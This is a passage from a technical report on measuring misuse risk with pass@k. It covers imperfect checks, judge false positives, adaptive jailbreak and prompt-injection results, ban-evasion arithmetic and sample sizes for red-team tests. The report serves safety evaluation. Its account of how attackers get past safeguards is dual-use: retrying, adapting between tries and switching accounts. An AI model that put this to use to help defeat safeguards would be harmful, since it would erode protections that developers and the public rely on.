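The ceiling depends mostly on f. Cutting f from 5% to 0.1% raises the ceiling from 15.4% to 90%, while increasing s from 90% to 100% raises it only to 16.8%. An attacker who wrongly rejects a good output can keep trying, but wrongly accepting a bad one ends the search. Wrong rejections matter more when the attacker has very few tries, because there may not be another good output. In data that Iyengar analysed from a software-repair agent, filtering a single attempt through an imperfect check cut the success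 rate from 32.5% to 25.1%.

If the check accepts good and bad outputs equally often, it is useless and the ceiling is p. If f is zero, there is no ceiling. The per-attempt rate therefore describes an attacker with no check, and pass@k describes one with a perfect check. For attackers between these extremes, p still matters even with unlimited tries. With the same check, a model with a 10% success rate would have a ceiling of 66.7%, although its pass@k after 1,000 tries is almost the same as that of the 1% model.

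### Acting on several outputs

If the attacker can act on m accepted outputs instead of one, and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − (1 − 0.154)^m. This is the pass@k formula with m in place of k and 15.4% in place of p. It gives 57% for five outputs and 81% for ten. The check accepts about one output in 17, so collecting ten takes about 170 tries on average.

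If the attacker can easily act on each output and see whether it was good, acting serves as a perfect check and pass@k applies after all. But if the model keeps making the same convincing mistake, acting on a second output that repeats it doesn't help, and the 57% and 81% figures are too high.

An attacker who can score outputs, and not just accept or reject them, can draw all k outputs and act on the highest-scoring one. The chance of success then depends on how often the top-scoring outputs are good. Iyengar tested this with a score that combines the verdicts of many models, taken from *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025). On competition mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by accept-or-reject judges. On difficult science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time,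 slightly worse than relying on a single judge's verdict. Ranking can therefore beat the ceiling, but an evaluator can't assume that it will.

### Choosing at random, by vote or with a perfect check

Someone with no check at all can still pick the answer that comes up most often. Researchers have measured how much this helps by drawing many answers to each mathematics problem and applying different selection rules to the same answers:

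| Problems and model | Answers per problem | Random choice | Most common answer | Perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 27% | about 43% | 98% |
| GSM8K (school level), Llama-3-8B | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |

The MATH row comes from Iyengar and the others from Bay and Yearick. The models are old and small, and none of the problems is an attack, but the comparison isolates the effect of selection because only the rule for choosing an answer changes along each row.

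A vote can succeed even when the model is usually wrong, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. In the MATH-500 data, more than half of the model's answers were right on only 20% of the problems, but the right answer was the most common one on 45%. The vote's success rate had levelled off by about 64 answers per problem. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that going from 100 to 10,000 answers on MATH raised the success rate with a perfect check from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the biggest gain from voting or a learned scoring model was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

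When the most common answer to a problem is wrong, extra samples make the vote more likely to choose it. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) also found that perturbing the prompts to get more varied answers did not reliably improve voting on MATH.

Voting is probably least useful where repeated attempts matter most. If a model gives the right answer 1% of the time, voting selects it only if every wrong answer is rarer still. Two pieces of written advice also seldom match word for word, so someone has to decide which ones count as the same answer before counting the votes.

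### What imperfect checks did in practice

The best-known experiment on this is in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). It used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval (164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote to test Codex) and MBPP. Each task's original unit tests served as the imperfect check, and a much larger set of hidden tests stood in for actual correctness. The researchers sampled at least 200 programs per HumanEval task from each model, and 50 per MBPP task.

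Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For several weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt. No number of tries could raise these models to GPT-4o's rate, because extra tries only produce more passing programs of the same quality.

Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and charged a penalty for each faulty one that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of tries was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even with no penalty for additional tries. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero. More tries can hurt because tasks differ in difficulty. The easy tasks yield a correct program within a few tries, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where a passing program is more likely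 to be faulty. When an attacker is stuck on one task, accepted attempts don't become less reliable in this way, but the attacker must still weigh the gain from a success against the loss from a failure. At the 15.4% ceiling, acting is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 5.5 times the loss.

Stronger models are not necessarily easier to check. Iyengar found that their wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests more often, with the share rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the earlier finding because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. In the running example, raising p from 1% to 10% lifts the ceiling to 66.7% if f stays at 5%, but only to 33.3% if f rises to 20%. A value of f measured on last year's model may therefore be badly out of date.

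Iyengar also found that forecasts of the success rate made by extending the perfect-check curve were off by 6 to 24 percentage points when the check was a real one.

An example from security research is closer to an attack. Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*, ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on code that contained a flaw he already knew about. He counted eight reports of the real flaw, 28 false reports and 66 runs that found nothing (the published counts add up to 102). The check here is the model's own decision to report a flaw, and about 22% of its reports were right. On a larger body of code, Heelan put the ratio of useful reports to noise at about 1 to 50. He added that the noise doesn't matter to someone who can verify the reports, because they can filter out the nonsense even if it makes up 99% of the output.

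The ceiling may be much higher for newer models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a search of open-source software with Claude Mythos Preview. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 reported flaws that the model had rated as high or critical in severity, and confirmed that 90.6% were real. The code and procedure differ from Heelan's, so comparing the two figures doesn't measure progress, and an attacker would still have to turn a real flaw into a working attack. Still, a threshold decision based on the assumption that false leads will overwhelm attackers could quickly become obsolete.

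### False successes in the evaluator's own count

The evaluator's judge makes mistakes too, and they accumulate with the number of tries. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs as successes. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless outputs is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63.4%. A model that never succeeds would then get the same pass@100 as the true value for a model that succeeds 1% of the time. The same judge adds at most one percentage point to the per-attempt rate.

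A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a true pass@100 of 9.5%, just under a 10% limit. If the judge catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures, the measured pass@100 is 66.5%, and about one flag in 12 marks a real success.

If a judge wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless responses, then with 100 responses per request, those errors alone would produce about 25 successes in 50 requests, which is what Nguyen and colleagues recorded. Feng and colleagues count a request as broken if the judge flags any of the N tries, so a small rate of false flags gives every request a success rate above zero and pushes forecasts for large N towards 100%.

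The 63.4% is a worst case for a judge with this error rate. If a model always refuses in the same words, a judge that labels identical text the same way will flag every copy or none, so extra tries don't raise the chance of a false flag. Varied outputs bring that chance closer to 63.4%.

Evaluators can try to subtract the judge's errors, which works tolerably when successes are common but fails when they are rare. With s and f now describing the judge, the true rate is (flagged rate − f) / (s − f). In the example with a true rate of 0.1%, the judge flags 1.089% of outputs, and the formula gives the right answer if f is exactly 1%. But if the evaluator knows only that f is between 0.8% and 1.2%, the estimate can fall anywhere from below zero to 0.3%.

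### Confirming recorded successes

Checking the flagged outputs by hand usually takes less work than getting a judge accurate enough to rely on alone. A test with 50 requests and 100 trials of each produces 5,000 outputs, of which a judge with a 1% false-flag rate wrongly flags about 50. A reviewer can read those in a day or two. For false flags to contribute less than 1% over 100 tries, the judge would need a false-flag rate of about 1 in 10,000. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 harmless outputs with no false flags.

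An analysis plan should therefore require a second check of every recorded success before counting it towards pass@k. If this check independently passes only 2% of the false flags, the chance of at least one false success in 100 tries falls from 63.4% to 2%.

The second check has to be of a different kind, because asking the same judge again removes only its random errors, as Monteuuis and colleagues found. Adding more judges may not be enough. In the mathematics data that Iyengar used, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, and Bay and Yearick cite an estimate that nine judge models are equivalent to only about two independent votes. The evaluator can check an exploit by running the saved code against a fresh copy of the target. Someone with the relevant expertise can assess advice without seeing the judge's verdict.

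Reviewers should check the saved output rather than repeat the attack. An attack that succeeds on 1% of attempts will fail 99% of the time when repeated, so requiring it to work again would discard nearly all the genuine successes that pass@k is meant to count.

Evaluators should also confirm how serious the success is. In Anthropic's review, 90.6% of the flaws were real, but only 62.4% were both real and as severe as the model had rated them. If the threshold decision concerns severe harm, the lower figure is the relevant one.

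Checking only the flagged outputs can lower the count of successes but never raise it. The language-model judge in Ye and colleagues' tests missed 44% of safety violations, so an evaluator using it would count too few successes, however carefully people reviewed its flags. The plan should therefore also send reviewers a sample of recorded failures, including those the judge scored as close to a success. Where reviewers can't settle a case, the cautious course is to calculate pass@k with and without it and see whether the decision changes.

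An evaluator can also mix the confirmed outputs with bad ones and ask people with the skills assumed in the threat model to sort them. The share of good outputs these people accept is an estimate of the attacker's s, and the share of bad outputs they accept is an estimate of f. Without such a measurement, a decision-maker has little basis for counting the attacker's confusion as part of a safeguard's protection, and it is safer to assume a perfect check and use pass@k.

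## What a failed try changes

The formula for pass@k assumes that a failed try changes nothing, so the next try against the same target has the same chance of success. This is true for some attacks, but in others the attacker or the defender learns something from the failure.

### When a failure changes nothing

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) divides the targets of cyberattacks into stateful environments, which a failed try can change, and non-stateful ones, which the attacker can reset or copy. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful. A program on the attacker's own computer is non-stateful because each try can start from an identical copy. The paper uses pass@k for non-stateful environments and pass@1 for stateful ones, where it assumes the attacker has only one chance to break in.

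One attack can involve both kinds of environment. An attacker might fail 99 times against a private copy of some software, find an exploit that works, and then use it on a live system, where defenders see only one attempt. A pass@1 measured on a model without this preparation would understate the attacker's chance of success on the live system.

Wei and colleagues measured how much preparation helps a model on tasks from a security competition for high school students. They let the model revise its own working procedure on 54 practice tasks, then tested it on 36 others. The average number of test tasks it failed on a single try fell from 16.2 to 13.2, so its success rate rose from 55% to 63%. Their evidence that training the model on its own successful runs also helps is less clear. They report an improvement on the test tasks, but their breakdown of failures shows slightly more failed tasks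 after training.

### When a failure teaches the attacker

In a non-stateful environment the attacker can also learn between tries. Wei and colleagues gave an imagined attacker a budget of eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, at a cost of under $36. The model was Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, which anyone can download. In one version of the test it simply tried each task again. In the other, it used its latest failure to adjust its next try. The table gives the share of the 36 tasks solved by each point:

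| Tries (k) | Plain resampling | Adjusting after each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.1% | 55.0% |
| 2 | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| 10 | 80.6% | 81.4% |

The first row differs only by chance, since a first try has no earlier failure to learn from. Adjustment was ahead from the second try on, but by the tenth its lead was only 0.3 of a task. Adjusted tries also used more of the budget, which covered up to 33 plain tries but at most 15 adjusted ones. Wei and colleagues still rank adjustment as the most dangerous of the five methods they compared within the budget, and report a best relative gain of more than 40% over the starting rate of 58%, to about 81%. The direction of the result is believable, but a test of one open model on school-level tasks is weak evidence about its size.

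Learning also changes how an evaluator has to measure pass@k. Chen and colleagues' estimator can draw any k trials from the n available because their order doesn't matter. When each try builds on the one before, the order does matter, so the evaluator has to run whole sequences and count how many include a success by try k, as Wei and colleagues did. If p₁ is the chance of success on the first try, p₂ the chance on the second if the first failed, and so on, then:

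- P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

Suppose the first try has a 1% chance of success and each failure raises the next try's chance by a tenth of its value, to 1.1% on the second try and 1.21% on the third. The attacker then has a 44% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, compared with 18% if the chance stays at 1%.

CAISI found a far larger effect when people developed new attacks for a specific model. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the version before it, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff and UK AISI red-teamers then developed attacks for this model on a random subset of tasks in a simulated workplace and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings,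 which suggests that an attacker may not need detailed knowledge of the target.

If every try with the old attack had an independent 11% chance of success, an attacker would need 15 tries to match the new attack's success rate on a single try. The attacker can also repeat the new attack, and repetition raised success rates in CAISI's 25-try experiment. CAISI doesn't report how many failures it took to develop the new attacks, so the result shows how much p can rise but not how quickly.

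A pass@k calculated by rerunning a fixed attack can therefore understate the risk from an attacker who adapts between tries. Of the seven earlier cyber evaluations that Wei and colleagues reviewed, five allowed repeated tries, but none let the attacker adjust the instructions between tries.

An evaluator can instead build adaptation into the test. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes an automated attacker that combines techniques known to work and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reports a success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it says is still a meaningful risk. But the 1% is a share of all attacks, so it doesn't show how many environments had at least one successful attempt.

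### When a failure exposes the attacker

Treating every stateful target as a single chance is too strict, because many failures go unnoticed. Suppose each failed try has a probability d of ending the campaign, for example because the developer bans the account or the target's owner closes off the route. The attacker reaches try j only if the previous j − 1 tries all failed without ending the campaign, which has probability [(1 − p)(1 − d)]^(j−1). Multiplying this by p and adding up the results for every possible j gives a geometric series, whose sum is:

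- P(ever succeeding) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

The next table uses a per-attempt success rate of 1%.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Success within 50 tries | Success with no limit on tries | Average number of tries, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | 100% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 38.6% | 91.0% | 91 |
| 1% | 31.9% | 50.3% | 50 |
| 5% | 16.0% | 16.8% | 17 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 9 |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 1 |

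When d is 100%, the formula gives p, the per-attempt rate. When d is zero, an attacker who never gives up always succeeds. In between, the chance of success is p multiplied by the average number of tries the attacker gets to make. For example, if p is 1% and d is 5%, the attacker makes about 17 tries on average and has about a 17% chance of success.

The risk depends almost entirely on the ratio of d to p. With a risk limit R of 10% and p at 1%, d has to be at least 9.1%. If a new model doubles p to 2%, d has to be at least 18.4%, so monitoring that was good enough for the old model may not be for the new one.

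Closing one account is not enough if the attacker can continue the campaign from another. If d is 5% but the attacker can open five accounts in turn, and nothing links them, the chance of success rises from 16.8% to 60%. Treating d as constant is also a simplification. Monitoring may become more likely to catch an attacker as failures accumulate, and a patient attacker may spread the tries out to avoid this.

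### Evidence on exposure

Published measurements of d for AI services are hard to find. Developers ban accounts, limit how fast users can send requests and monitor for misuse, but the number of bans isn't enough to calculate d, because it leaves out failed tries that nobody noticed. A developer could estimate d by having testers attack the live service without warning the monitoring team. If 20 test accounts made 400 failed tries in total by the time the team had banned them all, the estimate of d would be 20/400, or 5%. If the team had banned none of them after 400 failed tries, d would probably be below 0.75%, and an attacker with a 1% chance per try and no limit on tries would have at least a 57% chance of success. Because the estimated risk depends heavily on d, a decision-maker who assumes 5% without such a test is largely assuming the risk too.

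Passwords offer a precedent for limiting tries. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for logging in to government services, requires a service to disable a password, code or device after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts to use it on an account. NIST says it chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess, for example of a six-digit code, against the trouble of recovering a locked account.

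With a six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. An attack with a 1% success rate per try would have a 63.4% chance of succeeding within 100 tries, and keeping that chance under 10% would mean stopping the attack after ten. A safe limit on tries therefore depends on the success rate per try, so developers can't just copy the limit used for passwords.

NIST's rules for fingerprints and other biometrics limit both the success rate per attempt, p, and the number of attempts, k. The system must wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000. After five consecutive failures it must impose a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and after 50 it must switch biometric login off. For systems that can detect fakes, such as copied fingerprints, these limits rise to ten and 100. If the attempts were independent, 50 of them would give an impostor about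 a 0.5% chance of being accepted. They may well not be independent, since the same finger goes on the same sensor each time, but a threshold decision needs the same two limits, a maximum p and a maximum k, which together imply a risk.

Many limits only slow the attacker down. According to another NIST standard, reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, most automatic lockouts are temporary because permanent ones would let an attacker deliberately shut out legitimate users. OWASP's *2.2.1 Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, part of a checklist for web developers, allows no more than 100 failed attempts per hour on a single account, or 2,400 a day. At that rate, an attack that works once in a million tries would have a 0.24% chance of success in a day and about 7% in 30 days. To convert a rate limit into k, a threat model has to include how long the attacker keeps trying.

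Failed attempts are also harder to identify in AI systems than in login software. A wrong password is unmistakably a failed attempt, but a refused question about chemistry may come from an attacker or a student. Banning users after ten refusals would affect some of both, so developers have reason to be less strict than a bank's login page.

### Retries within a long attack

Retries can make a long attack much more likely to succeed, as in the earlier 20-step example, but how much they help depends on how much progress the attacker loses with each failure. If an attack has ten steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success, the attacker completes all ten about 0.1% of the time without retries and 72.8% of the time with up to five tries per step.

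Five tries at the whole attack, starting from the beginning each time, would give only a 0.5% chance of success. Retrying single steps helps the attacker so much because completed steps stay completed. With no limit on tries, an attacker who keeps this progress needs 20 step attempts on average to finish, compared with 2,046 for one who has to return to the first step after every failure. An evaluator who reruns an agent from the start in every trial may therefore badly underestimate an attacker who can save a half-finished attack and resume it.

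Retrying helps an attacker less when a failed attempt can expose them. If the attacker can retry each step indefinitely but each failure ends the campaign with probability d, the formula from the previous table gives 1/(1 + d) for a step with a 50% chance, so a ten-step attack succeeds with probability 1/(1 + d)^10. That is 61% if d is 5%, 16% if d is 20%, and 0.1% if d is 100%, the same as with no retries. Defenders have more chances to detect a long attack, which is a reason to monitor the early steps as well as the last one.

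These figures also assume that each retry has a 50% chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. If the model can always do half of such steps and never the other half, retries don't help, and the chance of completing every step stays at 0.1%.

### Measuring the whole campaign

An evaluator can avoid estimating p, d and the effect of learning separately by treating the whole campaign as one attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does this in a simulation where each attempt is a project with a start date and a length. The chance of success depends on how much time the attacker has spent, with separate curves for attackers who face the safeguards and those who don't. If a universal jailbreak (one that works on nearly any request) becomes public partway through a project, the attacker keeps their progress and continues along the no-safeguards curve. The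 simulation also takes the number of attempts and the expected damage per success as inputs, and produces an annual risk.

A randomised trial can supply evidence for such curves. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on tasks that model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Four of the 77 participants with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%).

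Hong and colleagues let participants attempt each task as many times as they could in eight weeks. The median number of attempts needed to succeed ranged from two to eight, depending on the task and group. At least half of the eventual successes on each task would therefore have counted as failures in a test that allowed one attempt. On the cell-culture task, the group with the models succeeded about six days sooner and with fewer attempts.

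The 5.2% already includes these retries, so using the number of laboratory attempts as k in the pass@k formula would count them twice. Here k can only be the number of people or campaigns. If 20 such novices worked separately, the chance that at least one would complete all three tasks is 66% with the models and 74% without. This comparison gives no sign that the models raised the risk, although the 66% might look alarming on its own.

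The trial also allows a check on estimates built from individual steps. Hong and colleagues used success rates from pilot simulations to decide how many participants they needed. The observed rates for cloning and virus production below are calculated from the differences and ratios they published.

| | Planned, internet only | Planned, with models | Observed, internet only | Observed, with models |
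|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| All three, if independent | 13.0% | 31.2% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The plan overestimated completion nearly threefold for the internet group and almost eightfold for the group with the models, mainly because cloning and virus production were much harder than expected. But multiplying the observed rates would have underestimated completion, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Allowing for that raises the products only to 2.2% and 2.8%, so people who succeeded at one task were probably also more likely to succeed at the others. Multiplying average step rates does not account for these people, who are the most likely to finish.

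With only nine completions, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The models are also more than a year old. Unlike real attackers, participants didn't have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. They could send cloning samples for sequencing every day and get results within 24 hours, which made it easier to learn from mistakes. Nobody risked discovery by failing, so the 5.2% describes a campaign in which d is zero.

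## How the chosen measure sets the number of trials

The biology trial produced too few successes to support firm conclusions. Automated tests with thousands of trials can have the same problem, because a well-protected model may not give the attacker a single success. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of trials and the measure. With a risk limit R of 5%, seven trials without a success are enough to show that pass^3 is under the limit, but pass@1,000 requires 58,404 trials without a success.

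### What a test without successes rules out

Suppose an evaluator runs 100 trials of one attack on one task and none succeeds. The true success rate p may still be above zero, because the evaluator may have been lucky. If the trials are independent and alike, the chance of no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For 100 trials it falls quickly as p rises:

| True success rate (p) | Chance of no successes in 100 trials |
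|---|---|
| 0.5% | 60.6% |
| 1% | 36.6% |
| 2% | 13.3% |
| 3% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.6% |

A true rate of 1% would produce this result in more than a third of tests, so the evaluator can't dismiss it. A rate of 5% would produce it in about one test in 170, which makes 5% hard to believe. Evaluators usually draw the line at one test in 20 and rule out any rate that would have produced no successes less often than that. The rate exactly on the line is the 95% upper confidence bound. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

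- upper bound on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 100 trials succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate p is 2.95%, close to the 3/n approximation. The 95% describes how often the method works. If p is above 2.95%, fewer than one in 20 tests of 100 trials will produce no successes and mislead the evaluator. The 95% isn't the probability that p is below 2.95%, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator had reason to believe before the test.

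Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a test with no successes should shift beliefs about the true success rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, zero successes are nearly 14 times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. A test of this size can therefore give good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

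### From the risk limit to the number of trials

If pass@k has to stay at or below R, then 1 − (1 − p)^k ≤ R. Moving the terms around gives (1 − p)^k ≥ 1 − R, and taking the k-th root of both sides gives the highest acceptable per-attempt rate:

- p ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k)

With R at 5% and 100 tries, p can be at most 0.0513%, or about 1 in 1,950. The test has to push the upper bound on p down to that level. With no successes, this requires 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k), which is the same as 0.05^(1/n) ≥ (1 − R)^(1/k). Taking logarithms and solving for n gives:

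- n ≥ k × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − R)

The table rounds n up to a whole number of trials.

| Tries (k) | Highest p for R = 5% | Trials, R = 5% | Trials, R = 10% | Trials, R = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 29 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 | 285 | 44 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 | 2,844 | 433 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 58,404 | 28,434 | 4,322 |

The number of trials an evaluator needs is proportional to the number of tries the attacker has. The evaluator needs about 58 trials per try when R is 5%, 28 when R is 10% and 4.3 when R is 50%. An evaluator who runs only as many trials as the attacker has tries, and sees no successes, can claim only that pass@k is below 95%. For instance, after 100 trials without a success, the evaluator can't rule out a per-attempt success rate of 2.95%, at which an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

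The cost grows in proportion to the number of trials. At the $3.81 a run that Irregular reported for its cryptography challenge, 1,000 tries would cost an attacker $3,810, while the evaluator's 58,404 trials would cost about $222,500. Lowering the confidence level from 99% to 95% cuts the number of trials by about a third, while raising R from 1% to 5% cuts it by about four-fifths.

Under pass^k, the required number of trials falls as k grows. Keeping pass^3 below 5% only requires p to be below 36.8%, the cube root of 0.05, and seven trials without a success are enough to show that. For pass^10, three are enough. Showing that pass@3 is below 5% takes 176. But seven trials without a success are also compatible with a 34.8% success rate, which would give an attacker who needs one success in ten tries a 98.6% chance. A developer who picks pass^k for an attack that has to work only once will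 therefore run far fewer trials, but they will show very little about the risk.

A reader can apply the formula to a published result only if the developer gives the number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that a reported 0% may not mean zero successes if the developer omits the denominator or the rounding rule. After no successes in 20 trials, the true rate could still be 13.9%; after none in 2,000, it could still be 0.15%. If the developer rounded to whole percentages, even nine successes in 2,000 trials would appear as 0%.

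When developers do give counts, they may not be counting trials. According to the same paper, one of Anthropic's denominators is a number of challenges, each scored on pass@30, and in a Gemini report Google counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds.

Some published sample-size recommendations are far smaller because they serve a different purpose. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends at least three responses per prompt, which is enough to find out in about 95% of cases whether a model usually refuses. An attacker with many tries is looking for the unusual response. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt and suggests stopping once they do. But if the true rate is 0.05%, 50 samples will contain no failures 97.5% of the time,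 and the estimate will settle at zero. Fifty samples without a failure can't even rule out a 99% chance that an attacker with 100 tries succeeds.

### When some trials succeed

When some trials succeed, the evaluator can calculate a confidence interval for p. If 10 of 1,000 trials succeed, the observed rate is 1%, and the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) gives a 95% interval of 0.48% to 1.83%. If p were 0.48%, only 2.5% of such tests would produce ten or more successes, and if p were 1.83%, only 2.5% would produce ten or fewer.

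Converting the interval takes one step. Because pass@k rises whenever p rises, the evaluator can put each end through 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the confidence level stays the same:

| Tries (k) | Lower end | Observed rate converted | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | 1% | 1.83% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 9.6% | 16.9% |
| 100 | 38% | 63% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 99.2% | 99.996% | effectively 100% |

An interval for p just over one percentage point wide becomes 46 points wide at 100 tries, because repeated tries can magnify an error in p. When p is near 1%, an error of a tenth of a percentage point moves pass@100 by about 3.7 points. By 1,000 tries the interval has narrowed again, because success is almost certain at both ends. The uncertainty is greatest when the expected number of successes, k × p, is around one. In that range, the evaluator may be unable to tell whether an attack is more likely to fail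 or succeed.

Converting the estimate first and then adding a symmetric margin of error can produce a badly wrong interval. If one of 1,000 trials succeeds, the converted estimate for 100 tries is 9.5%, and the usual approximation puts a margin of about 18 points on either side, for an interval from −8% to 27%. Converting the ends of the exact interval for the per-attempt rate instead gives 0.25% to 43%. The symmetric interval therefore includes impossible negative values and understates the worst case.

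A threshold decision depends only on the upper end of the confidence interval, so the evaluator can put the whole 5% allowance for error on that side, as in the calculation for tests with no successes. For 10 successes in 1,000 trials, this lowers the upper end from 1.83% to 1.69%, and the corresponding pass@100 from 84% to 82%.

A large enough test can also show that pass@k is under R despite a few successes. The next table is for 100 tries with R at 5%, where p can be at most 0.0513%. For each maximum number of successes the evaluator might decide beforehand to accept, it gives the trials needed and the chance that a model would pass.

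| Successes allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if p is half the highest acceptable rate | Chance of passing if p is a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,841 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 9,250 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 12,280 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | about 33,080 | 77% | effectively 100% |

With the minimum of 5,841 trials, a model whose true rate is half the highest acceptable rate will fail nearly four times in five. Running more trials is the only way to reduce these false alarms without weakening the standard. Under all four rules, a model with p exactly at the highest acceptable rate has about a 5% chance of passing.

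### Pooled bounds and the weakest task

Suppose the evaluator now has 40 tasks instead of one, runs 147 trials on each (5,880 in all) and sees no successes. Pooling the trials gives an upper bound of about 0.051% on the average success rate. This bound holds even if the tasks differ, because with the same number of trials per task and a given average rate, unequal rates make zero successes less likely than equal rates do. The formula then puts the average pass@100 below 5%. By Jensen's inequality, applying the formula to the average success rate can overstate the average pass@100 but not understate it.

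The weakest task may have a much higher success rate than the average. The evaluator has only 147 trials on any one task, too few to rule out a rate of 2%. An attacker who knew of a task with that rate and used all 100 tries on it would have an 87% chance of success, even though the average is under the limit.

To show that every task is under the limit, the evaluator needs 5,841 trials without a success on each task, or 233,640 for all 40. Those trials can also give 95% confidence that all 40 are under the limit at once, because any task above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing no successes.

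The evaluator needs more trials if some tasks produce successes and the goal is to name the ones that are safe. If all 40 tasks had success rates just over the limit, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one produced no successes and looked safe. The simplest correction divides the 5% error allowance by 40, which raises the requirement to 13,033 trials per task, or about 521,000 in total. Even a model with a success rate a tenth of the limit on every task would produce about 12 successes in 233,640 trials, so it would almost always fail a rule that allows none.

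With pooled trials, the formula for pass^k understates the average across tasks, so pooling is not cautious for this measure. For example, seven pooled trials could all fail even if attempts always succeed on a third of the tasks and never succeed on the rest. The average pass^3 would then be about 33%, well over the 5% limit.

Running more trials per task also can't make up for testing too few tasks when the attacker may face a new one. If 40 randomly chosen tasks produce no successes, up to 7.2% of similar tasks could be completely vulnerable, however many trials the evaluator runs on each. Lowering that upper bound below 5% takes 59 tasks without a success, for the same reason that showing a single try's success rate is below 5% takes 59 trials without one.

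Milletarì and Kundu simulated how much an evaluator can err by ignoring this. They gave 20 artificial tasks random success rates between 0 and 100% and ran each task 20 times. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, while accounting for there being only 20 tasks gave 7.3 points. An evaluator who used the first figure would have underestimated the uncertainty about performance on new tasks by a factor of nearly three.

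Singh and Singh give a bound that allows for both a limited number of tasks and an attacker with more tries than the evaluator has trials per task. The evaluator counts the tasks on which at least one of n trials succeeded and finds the upper end, U, of the Clopper–Pearson interval for that share. Then:

- average pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − U)^(k/n)

Suppose that on 200 randomly chosen tasks with ten trials each, eight tasks (4%) produce at least one success. The 95% interval for that share is 1.7% to 7.7%, so the average pass@50 could be anywhere from 1.7% to 33%. Without allowing for sampling error, the range is 4% to 18.5%, about half as wide. Singh and Singh describe the bound as deliberately conservative, since it ignores how many successes each task produced.

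### Estimating rare outputs with fewer runs

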